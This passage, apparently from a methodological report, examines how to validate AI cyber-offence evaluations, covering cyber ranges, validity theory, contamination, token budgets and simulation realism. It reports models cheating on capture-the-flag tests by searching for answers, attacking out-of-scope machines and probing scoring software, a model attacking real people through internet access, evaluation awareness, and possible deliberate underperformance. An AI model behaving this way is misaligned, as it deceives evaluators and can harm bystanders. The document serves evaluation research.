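average number of steps completed = *p*(1 − *p*³²) ÷ (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.95 the model averages about 15 steps and finishes 19% of its runs. At *p* = 0.98 it averages about 23 steps and finishes 52%. The average number of steps rises by half while complete takeovers nearly triple, so someone who looks only at the average will underestimate the change. The formula is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and some networks have several routes.

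Evaluators can address this by reporting the share of complete takeovers next to the average, and the pass rate at each step among the runs that reached it. Pass rates for late steps need careful interpretation because only the more successful runs get that far. Evaluators can also weight steps by the hours a human expert would need, but a step that takes a person a day may take a model a minute. As a check, they can rank the models under several reasonable weightings. If the order changes, they should not present any one ranking as a ranking of hacking ability.

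### Generalisability: more ranges or more runs

Generalisability is whether a score would hold up with other tasks, occasions and scorers. Messick describes a conflict between depth and breadth, since a long task leaves little time for others. Cyber ranges are a clear case because they are expensive to build, which tempts evaluators to rerun one range many times rather than build another.

An illustrative calculation shows how little that can achieve. Suppose that evaluators test many models on many ranges, scoring a run 1 if the model takes over the network and 0 if not. They then divide the variation in scores into parts. Lasting differences between models have a variance of 0.04. Some models do unusually well or badly on particular ranges, which adds 0.03 (the model-by-range component). Differences between runs of the same model on the same range add 0.12. If each model makes *k* runs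 on each of *r* ranges, the generalisability coefficient is:

coefficient = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.03/*r* + 0.12/(*r* × *k*))

The coefficient is the share of variation in average scores that comes from lasting differences between models. It is also roughly the correlation to expect between these averages and the averages from repeating the exercise with a new set of ranges.

| Design | Runs per model | Coefficient |
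| --- | --- | --- |
| One range, 10 runs | 10 | 0.49 |
| One range, 100 runs | 100 | 0.56 |
| Six ranges, 1 run on each | 6 | 0.62 |
| Six ranges, 10 runs on each | 60 | 0.85 |

Six runs spread over six ranges give a higher coefficient than a hundred runs on one. Extra runs shrink only the last term, so even an unlimited number on a single range would not raise the coefficient above 0.57.

These figures concern the ranking of models. A developer deciding about one model usually cares about its success rate, and the measured rate also depends on how easy the chosen ranges happen to be. If differences in difficulty between ranges add a variance of 0.02, the typical error in a model's measured success rate is about 25 percentage points with one range and ten runs, and about 10 points with six ranges and ten runs each. The typical error is the better figure for a release decision because the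 coefficient also depends on which models are compared. The coefficient falls when the models are about equally good, even if the test is just as precise.

The calculation treats the six ranges as a random draw from all the ranges that might have been used. Six ranges from one company will probably share its habits, such as where it hides passwords, in which case they provide less information than six independent ranges would. The coefficient also covers only other ranges of the same kind, so a high value is not evidence that the score applies to real companies.

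Scorers are another source of error. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no measure of agreement between scorers that corrects for chance. Where one automatic rule does all the scoring, as it may on a range, nobody can calculate agreement because there is no second scorer. An evaluator could produce the missing evidence with little effort by having two people judge a sample of logs without seeing the automatic result. For scores that decide deployment, Caban's own suggested minimum is 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

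### External: other results that should agree with the score

If a range measures the ability to attack networks, its scores should correlate with other measures of that ability (convergent evidence) and correlate less with measures of different abilities (discriminant evidence). For example, range scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other ranges and on expert-level exploitation puzzles than with scores on legal reasoning tests.

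Convergent evidence is easy to get for AI models, but discriminant evidence is hard to get because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Almost any two benchmarks will therefore correlate across a few years' worth of models. A high correlation between two cyber ranges proves little until the evaluator has allowed for general ability, for instance by comparing models of similar overall strength. Correlations also disappear when scores bunch together. If every model fails a range, its scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on any other test.

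Experiments avoid part of this difficulty. Messick thought that expected differences between groups, or expected changes after a treatment, were probably better evidence of what a score means than correlations were. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, should do much better on a range than general programmers. Further training on intrusion should raise a model's score more than the same amount of training on something else. If either prediction failed, the range would be measuring something other than skill at intrusion.

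This aspect also covers how well scores agree with outcomes outside testing, such as incident records. That agreement is especially important when people use the scores to make decisions.

### Consequential: effects of using the score

The consequential aspect covers the effects of using a score, intended or not. Messick held that bad effects count against validity only if they come from one of his two threats. Suppose a government denies hospital security teams access to a model because it scored high on a cyber range, and hospitals are harmed as a result. If the score was high only because the range had no defenders, the harm came from a defect in the measurement. If the model really was as dangerous as the score indicated, the measurement was sound and the harm is a matter for policy.

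Falsely low scores matter as much as falsely high ones. In education, a falsely low score usually hurts the person who took the test. A falsely low hacking score may instead help the developer, who can then release the product, and harm companies that had no part in the test.

Tests can also change what they measure. Salaudeen and colleagues warn of teaching to the test, in which developers train for the benchmark and the ability behind it hardly changes. They point out that the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. This gives developers a reason to want low scores on dangerous tasks. A developer could train a model to refuse or fail the kind of task that appears in tests while leaving its skill largely intact. To look for this, evaluators can compare the model's results on the official range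 with its results on a private one that the developer has never seen. Failing the official range but passing the private one would be suspicious, provided the two are about equally hard.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Few evaluators can collect evidence on all six aspects, and Salaudeen and colleagues suggest choosing which evidence to collect based on the claim being made. They treat content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity as separate instead of combining them as Messick did.

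If the claim is that a model would take over the same range again, the evaluator has measured that outcome directly. The evaluator only needs to show that the runs covered the relevant conditions and that the result holds if those conditions change. A claim that the model would take over real company networks concerns a different outcome, which can also be observed. For that claim, the evaluator mainly needs criterion validity, meaning evidence that range scores predict takeovers of real networks. Without such evidence, the evaluator has to argue from range scores to skill at intrusion, which nobody can observe directly, and from that skill to success on real networks. A claim that the model has the skill of an expert hacker is about the ability itself and needs the structural, convergent and discriminant evidence.

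One worked example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Experts wrote the questions, which supports a claim about accuracy on questions of that kind. But the original study did not compare GPQA with other science tests, so it does not show whether accuracy would be similar on questions in another format.

The practical difference from Messick is that prediction can be enough to justify using a test. If scores on one mathematics test reliably forecast scores on another, a college can use them even if nobody agrees on what ability they reflect. Relying on prediction alone is riskier for cyber tests, because a correlation between range scores and attacks that held for last year's models could break when a new model succeeds by a different method or companies change their defences. An evaluator who knows why the correlation held has some chance of anticipating this.

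In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to 19 studies of behaviour that could let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception or copying itself. Three of the team rated each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. None of the studies reached high external validity. They argue that researchers may never reach it responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test could cause the harm being studied. Cyber evaluators can get round this problem by attacking a real network with its owner's consent, but researchers on loss of control mostly have no equivalent option.

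### Checks that benchmark designers make

Bean and colleagues started their benchmark review with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

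Most papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. On the content aspect, 12.3% of the benchmarks drew their tasks entirely from data that was easy to get, which can bias results in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers picked to make the arithmetic simple, so success on it does not predict success with awkward numbers. Designers of a cyber range may likewise choose flaws that a player can find in the time available.

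Scoring relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 21.1% required a structured output format that could itself cause a model to make errors. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. As external evidence, 35.2% included a comparison with similar benchmarks, 32.4% with human performance and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.

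The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read a random sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately (an average of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covered published academic benchmarks, but developers and governments privately run some of the tests that matter most for release decisions, and those may be better or worse. Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the ability and say what the definition excludes, measure its parts separately, and test for unrelated skills that might affect the score. A team building a range could do all of this before running the first model.

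### Rival theories of validity

An evaluator could work through all six of Messick's aspects without saying what hacking ability is. Freiesleben (2026) makes this objection to both Messick and Kane in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. In his view, they concentrate on the inferences people draw from a score and offer little help in working out what it measures. He prefers the older theory of Cronbach and Meehl, in which a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of relations to other constructs and to things people can observe.

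Freiesleben turns the theory into four steps. Researchers first write down the network. For hacking, they might propose that skill at taking over computer networks combines finding flaws, using stolen passwords and avoiding notice, and that it correlates with programming skill but has little to do with writing poetry. They then build a test for each narrow task and check whether many models' scores are related as the network predicts. If they aren't, the researchers revise either the network or the benchmark. The data cannot show which is at fault, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

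Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject both approaches in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. This definition is appealing because correlations can arise in many ways. A thermometer is valid because temperature changes its readings, whatever else those readings correlate with. Borsboom also doubted that relations alone could define many psychological terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks were sparse because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas anyone can run one model on hundreds.

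His own objection to the causal theory is that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than behave as if it did. Research on the inner workings of models has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. Shepard (2016) objects in *Evaluating test validity* that scores nearly always have several causes. Practice on similar questions raises an intelligence score, just as a larger token budget raises a range score. She thinks the definition works only if the attribute accounts for all the variation. That seems too strong, since a difference in ability can cause a difference in scores without being the only cause. But if the definition allows other causes, a badly contaminated test can still be valid, and Borsboom and colleagues accept something close to this. They say that calling a test valid does not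 imply that it is reliable, unbiased or able to predict anything, so a range could meet their standard and still be no use for a release decision.

Freiesleben's case is strongest for abstractions such as reasoning or morality. Taking over a network is an observable event, so a claim about how often a model would do it depends more on evidence of prediction than on a theory of hacking. Evaluators need a network of relations when they speak of "cyber capability" in general and want to infer untested skills from tested ones. Freiesleben grants that his preferred theory would have to borrow from Messick and Kane to address the legal and ethical implications of scores, and a deployment decision has both kinds of implications. The causal theory is still useful for designing experiments. Evaluators can change a model's training or budget and see how the score changes, which psychologists can rarely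 do with people.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick's most disputed decision was to count the effects of testing as part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, calls this a fatal flaw because it combines what a score means with whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Evidence on one does not make up for a lack of evidence on the other. For example, proof that a biology examination matches the syllabus does not show that schools should refuse diplomas to those who fail it, and a fall in the dropout rate after the examination is introduced does not show that it measures biology. Messick's 1989 definition called for one integrated judgement covering both meaning and use, and Cizek says that nobody has produced one. He would first establish what the score means, then justify its use with the methods of programme evaluation,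 such as cost-benefit analysis and consulting the people affected.

Shepard replies that purpose matters from the start, because nobody can design a good test without knowing its use. A test that places pupils in classes has to be most precise near the cut-off mark, while one that compares countries has to suit all their curricula. She adds that testing experts taught courts and the public to take "valid" to mean fit for the purpose, and cannot now switch to a narrower meaning. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose staff for better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded black workers, and although they might have measured intelligence, the company had no evidence that scores were related to performance in those jobs.

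Shepard does not defend all of Messick's framework. He arranged validity in a two-by-two table that crossed evidence and consequences with interpretation and use. She considers the table a mistake because it encouraged people to separate things that belong together. She prefers Kane's method, which lets evaluators begin with the claims that matter most for the intended use. Messick answered his critics that he had added nothing to validity, because values already affect what testers choose to measure and what they call it. The label "dangerous capability," for example, reflects a value judgment.

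Both sides would require a developer to show what a range score means and to justify acting on it, so much of their disagreement is about the word "validity". Still, Cizek's separation has a practical advantage for release decisions. When one verdict covers both questions, thorough evidence on the range's scoring can distract from limited evidence that restricting the model would help. Writing a separate judgement for each question makes this less likely. Shepard's point about design still applies when the questions are separated, because a developer who will restrict any model that succeeds in more than one run in twenty needs a test that is precise around that rate.

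Cizek allows one exception, when the results of using a test expose a fault in what its scores are taken to mean. The psychologist Robert Guion described an experiment that rated men and women on how fast they packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line stood so close that the men, whose arms were longer on average, had no room to work quickly. Their higher failure rate showed that the test partly measured arm length. Similarly, an AI model can score too low if evaluators give it a command-line tool that better suits another developer's models. The mistake may come to light only when an attacker gives the "weak" model a different tool and it succeeds.

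## Checking that the test conditions did not produce the score

A model can fail a cyber test because it ran out of computing budget, or pass because it found the answer on the internet. Either way, the score is poor evidence of its skill at intrusion. Evaluators should check the runs for such faults before they argue about whether the score applies to real companies, because a more realistic simulation would not correct them. Shortcuts and published solutions inflate scores, while small budgets and overly easy tasks hide ability. A model's awareness of being tested can raise or lower its score, and switching off safeguards changes what the test measures.

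### Shortcuts and invalid solves

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports how often models tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles with a stated scope. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside that scope, or did something the rules prohibited, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model read the record of each run and marked any rule-breaking. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases they had found by hand to see how many it missed. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds, though any remaining false alarms would inflate them.

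The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

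With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal. Common cheating tactics included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target and probing the test software for the answer.

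These are rates of attempted cheating, so they do not mean that 8–14% of AISI's published successes are false. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated those results. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, instead reports successful cheating in past tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It occurred in at least 0.3% of runs on the public benchmark Cybench and at least 4.8% on an internal benchmark of known software flaws. On the internal benchmark, models had crashed the target server rather than exploit the flaw.

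Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's study, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of what the model did.

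Evaluators can also use logs to find solves that broke no rule but took little skill. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models at puzzles from four public benchmarks. They counted a flag as earned only if the log showed the model exploiting the target before the flag appeared. Between 62% and 87% of recovered flags met that standard, depending on the benchmark. Applying it cut every model's score by 17.4–22.6% and changed the rankings, although the six models were close enough in strength to change places easily. Language models judged whether an exploit had occurred. Security researchers who rechecked a sample without seeing the verdicts agreed on 93.5% of the earned solves and 86.7% of those without a demonstrated exploit. A keyword search for suspicious commands was almost useless, because the same command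 can be used for legitimate analysis or to read a flag that the designers left exposed.

Once reviewers have found invalid solves, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Suppose a model records 60 solves in 100 runs, and 14 of the solves are invalid. Counting those 14 as failures gives a success rate of 46 ÷ 100, or 46%, and assumes that the model would have failed all 14 without the shortcut. Dropping them gives 46 ÷ 86, or 53%, and assumes that it would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the other 86. If it would have solved all 14 honestly, the original 60% was right. If the model also cheated but still failed in six other runs, and the evaluator dropped those too, the rate would be 46 ÷ 80, or 57.5%.

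How evaluators score runs in which the model cheated can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. The margin was so wide because excluding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

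The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the affected tasks. If that is impossible, the evaluator should choose the main scoring rule before seeing the results and publish the rate under each rule. Hamin and Edelman also recommend stating clearly in the task prompt what the model may do, and METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

An attacker has no reason to respect a test's rules. A model that breaks into the scoring software to get the answer has shown some hacking skill, and a claim about its general ability should take that into account. But a real company has no scoring software with the answer in it, so solving the test this way is not evidence that the model could take over a company's network.

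### Published solutions

Most capture-the-flag benchmarks reuse puzzles from past contests, and contestants often publish walkthroughs afterwards. A model may look up a walkthrough during the test, which the log will show. The walkthrough may also have been in the model's training data, which is much harder to detect.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, avoided contamination by entering AI agents in five live contests whose puzzles nobody had yet published. Their software presented all the agents to the organisers as one team and passed on only the first correct answer to each puzzle. Each agent saw only its own progress, so one agent's success did not affect the others. The agents solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% on an older public benchmark. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the live puzzles may have been harder. Comparing the share of human teams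 that solved each puzzle would help show whether they were. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are long out of date, but evaluators can use the same design with new ones.

Lee and colleagues also reran the public benchmark after telling the agents not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the puzzles. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Memorised solutions would explain the drop, but the instruction may also have discouraged the agents from using legitimate knowledge, and part of the drop could be chance.

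Looking up answers had a clearer effect. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one case it installed a software package containing the answers to the entire benchmark.

Models seem to rarely recall a flag outright. In a study by Milner and colleagues, people traced 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered nine. This check would miss a model that remembered the method but not the flag, because the model would carry out a genuine exploit without having to discover it.

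Contamination raises scores. One sign is a higher success rate on puzzles published before the model's training ended than on equally hard ones published later. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) recommends live or regularly refreshed tasks, but evaluators then test each year's models on different tasks, which makes trends harder to follow. To compare models over time, evaluators can also keep a private set of tasks, provided they run it without internet access and nobody leaks it into training data.

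### Token budgets and tools

Web search can let a model cheat, but real attackers use it too, so it may still belong in a fair test. Evaluators also have to decide how long the model may work.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving models more room to work. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with large token budgets, repeated answer submissions, and software that summarised earlier work when a run outgrew the model's context window. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On the range The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

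"Still improving" has a precise meaning here:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

This measure gives the percentage points a model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. McFadyen and colleagues treated anything below one point as levelling off, which is a low threshold. Each model made 355 attempts, five at each of the 71 puzzles, so two extra solves during the last doubling of the token budget would have been enough for it to count as still improving. Some models that met the threshold may therefore have had little left to gain.

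How much a larger token budget raises the score depends on the task. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On a software benchmark that already allowed 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. Newer models generally make better use of large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate both current ability and recent progress.

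In the cyber tests, the models found out whether they had succeeded and could keep trying if they had not. This feedback is fairly realistic because an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but unlimited retries are not realistic on a monitored network.

Two signs that a token budget is too small are a success rate still climbing at the cap and many runs that end because they ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets instead of at one. An evaluator can then use the score at the budget that fits the attacker the claim is about, whether that is a well-funded state or a criminal with little money.

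Changes in tools can also make two tests hard to compare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI's cyber tests used to give models internet access as standard but no longer do. AISI describes the tighter controls, along with live monitoring of runs and redesigned tests, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It made these changes after a model used its internet access against real people. If a later model scores lower, it may be weaker or may just have had fewer tools. Running an older model under the new conditions would help separate these explanations.

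### Tests that have become too easy

A test can no longer measure how good models are once they solve nearly all of its tasks. This happened to the measure that AISI uses to track the growth of hacking ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the measure, which is based on a set of narrow cyber exercises. Each task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, for example, was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizons were doubling every 4.7 months.

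To estimate a model's horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to start failing. AISI's longest task was 12 hours, and only six were eight hours or longer. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. If a model never fails at tasks of up to 12 hours, a horizon of 15 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 150 hours.

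Six tasks is also a very small sample. If the tasks were drawn at random from all long cyber tasks, a model that solves only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. Evaluators would need to see a model solve 14 out of 14 tasks to rule out a true success rate below 80% with 95% confidence.

AISI capped these tests at 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons. The cap makes models comparable over time but limits their performance, so the horizons understate what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models need fewer tokens to solve cyber puzzles, so part of the growth in capped horizons may come from more efficient token use rather than an ability to do harder tasks.

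A ceiling hides the ability of the strongest models and makes unequal models look equal. Evaluators can recognise one by near-perfect scores on the hardest tasks, or by a horizon estimate whose margin of error extends far beyond the longest task. Harder tasks fix this, and AISI says it is building new ranges and adding active defences. Until an evaluator has such tasks, it is safer to report that a model's horizon is "at least" some length. The doubling time of 4.7 months is more reliable because it is based on earlier models that still failed some tasks. With any one of those models left out, AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

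### Awareness of being tested

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so its test results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

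A model can notice that it is being tested without acting differently. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

The 96% figure also concerns alignment tests, which examine what a model chooses to do, so it does not show that the model underperformed on purpose in tests of what it can do. A model that knows a network is simulated still needs the skill to take it over, so awareness casts little doubt on a success. Awareness is a stronger reason to doubt a failure, because the model could have failed on purpose. It might also make a model more willing to attack, if the model would have refused to attack a network it believed to be real.

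Evaluators should not assume that such refusals would protect real targets. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

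Evaluators can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its capability score by running the same tasks with obvious signs of a test and with as few as possible, then comparing success rates. They need many runs to detect a small effect. If a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs with the signs and 55 of 100 without them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +19 percentage points. Removing every clue is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite attempts to prevent this.

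### The model and the released product

Evaluators often test a version of a model that ordinary customers cannot use. AISI has switched off developers' cyber filters to measure a model's underlying ability, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing without cyber safeguards as standard. OpenAI says that external cyber tests run on its models with reduced safeguards did not reflect ordinary deployment.

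A score measured without safeguards is appropriate for estimating what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, or what an approved customer could do with an unfiltered version. It usually overstates what an attacker with an ordinary account could do, by an amount that depends on the attacker's persistence. Suppose that filters stop 95% of attack sessions and that the model succeeds in 60% of the rest. Each session then has a 3% chance of success. If the sessions are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰). Closing the attacker's account after the first blocked session would greatly lower that chance, and an attacker who learned which requests the filters missed would raise it.

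The description of the set-up should state which version the evaluators tested, which filters were on and what kind of account would give someone the same access. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the score describes the released product. Evaluators should also run the same tasks on that product, with testers who actively try to get past its safeguards. They should record refusals separately from failed attempts, because a model that refuses a request may be able to carry it out for someone who words it differently.

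## Setting the realism of a cyber range

A score can be free of these faults and still come from a network unlike any company's. The people who build a cyber range choose what to copy from real networks and what to simplify or leave out, and these choices limit the claims that the score can support. They cannot copy everything, because a full replica of a company would need its staff and its years of accumulated mistakes. Such a replica would also match only one company.

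Making a cyber range more realistic can make it harder to attack, as when the designer adds detection software, or easier, as when the designer adds employees who reuse passwords. A designer who adds only obstacles may build a network that is better defended than most of the companies it represents. A model's failure on that range would be weak evidence that it would also fail against those companies.

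### Physical and functional fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the target setting in a stated respect. Medical educators have argued about it for years because they must decide how lifelike a simulated patient should be. They usually take the word to mean how much a simulator looks, feels and acts like a human patient, according to *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues, 2014). Hamstra and colleagues propose replacing it with two narrower terms, "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", which correspond to what others call physical and functional fidelity. A block of foam that takes a stitch much as skin does has little physical resemblance to a patient but is well aligned with the task of stitching a wound. They want designers to focus mostly on functional task alignment.

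Their reason is that closer resemblance has often failed to improve learning. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators, some costing nearly six figures, with simpler ones. Trainees used them to learn to interpret body sounds, perform surgical techniques or manage emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Both kinds worked better than no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the high-fidelity kind, and the average differences were only 1–2%. A review across several professions, *Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions*, also found that higher fidelity did not always improve transfer to the job.

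These findings apply only partly to cyber ranges, because they concern learning rather than measurement. Students may learn stitching well on foam, but an examiner who has only watched a student stitch foam doesn't know how that student will cope when a patient bleeds. Norman and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that a lifelike appearance is worth much in itself, but it isn't evidence that scores from a crude range predict real attacks as well as scores from a detailed one.

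On a cyber range, physical resemblance includes the number of machines and the plausibility of the company's documents. Functional fidelity means that the attacker's actions have the same consequences as on a real network. A stolen password should open a second machine on the range if it would at a typical company, and a hasty search of the network should set off an alarm if it would there. Some features can contribute to both. For example, a hundred idle machines make the range look more like a real network, and they also serve a function if the model has to spend effort ruling them out. Appearance also matters more for a cyber range than for a foam block, because obviously fake documents may allow the model to detect that it is being tested.

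### What exercise designers make realistic

Military trainers have long had to choose which details of a simulated network to spend money on. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, delivered more than 125 cyber exercises to over 8,000 US defence personnel between 2011 and 2017. Participants most often asked for more realism. Some complained that the exercise tools differed from those they used on real operations, and one complained that the simulated contact with outside organisations was unrealistic. *R-EACTR* (Dobson, Podnar and colleagues, 2017) draws on this experience to set out a design framework with five elements: environment, adversary, communications, tactics and roles.

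Those exercises trained defenders against a simulated attacker. When evaluators test an AI model as an attacker, they have to simulate the defence instead. The last column of the table adapts the framework to that case.

| Element | In a military exercise | In a test of an AI attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Office space, network, software versions, time pressure | The network, its software and how recently anyone updated it |
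| Adversary | The attacker's type, skill, money and tools | The model, with the tools and budget of the attacker in the claim |
| Communications | How the team talks internally and to outside organisations | How an alert reaches someone who can act on it |
| Tactics | The team's skills and procedures | What defenders do about an alert, and how quickly |
| Roles | Defenders, attackers, controllers and assessors | Who plays the defenders and employees, and who can stop the run |

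Dobson and colleagues believe that neglecting any one element can make an exercise feel unrealistic. Their framework covers uniforms and meals because the exercise has to feel real to soldiers, but an evaluator of AI can ignore these. Communications are easier to overlook and more important. For example, good detection software does little for a company if its alerts arrive at two in the morning in an inbox that nobody reads until nine.

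Realism also costs money, so Dobson and colleagues weigh the cost of each detail against its benefit and stop when the exercise is realistic enough for training. An evaluator can apply the same rule when testing a claim. A detail is worth paying for if getting it wrong could change the conclusion about the claim.

The institute also simulated ordinary employees. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes software characters that browse the web, write documents and email each other. Each has a role and limited knowledge of events. The software operates a real web browser instead of just sending the same requests, because the designers expected players to notice shortcuts. In one exercise series, about 100 characters performed 1.65 million actions over 34,579 character-hours, or about 48 actions an hour each.

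Employees both help and hinder an AI attacker. On a network without them, everything an intruder does stands out, which makes detection easier than on a real network. But nobody reports an odd email or a machine that has stopped working, which makes detection harder.

The institute's evidence that its characters were realistic is thin. The characters were too active in the first week, so the researchers reduced their activity based on feedback from participants and observers and on how the network behaved. Updyke and colleagues do not report comparing the adjusted activity with that of a real office. They surveyed participants in three exercises, but only 22 of 62 replied. Those who did rated the realism highly, and the exercises with higher realism ratings also scored higher for training value. Nobody measured whether the teams later did better on real operations.

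### The DARPA intrusion-detection tests

The classic example of unchecked realism comes from 1998 and 1999, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the tests. Real traffic contains private and sensitive material, so the laboratory generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks. Its researchers Haines, Rossey and Lippmann called both "realistic" in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*.

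In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh found very little published evidence that MIT Lincoln Laboratory's test traffic was realistic. The laboratory said that its traffic resembled what it had observed at Air Force bases, but it published few measures of the similarity. These were mainly the wording of emails and how often people used certain programs, and neither showed whether the traffic would trigger a normal number of false alarms. This omission was serious because the laboratory judged each system by the attacks it caught relative to the false alarms it raised, and false alarms come from ordinary traffic.

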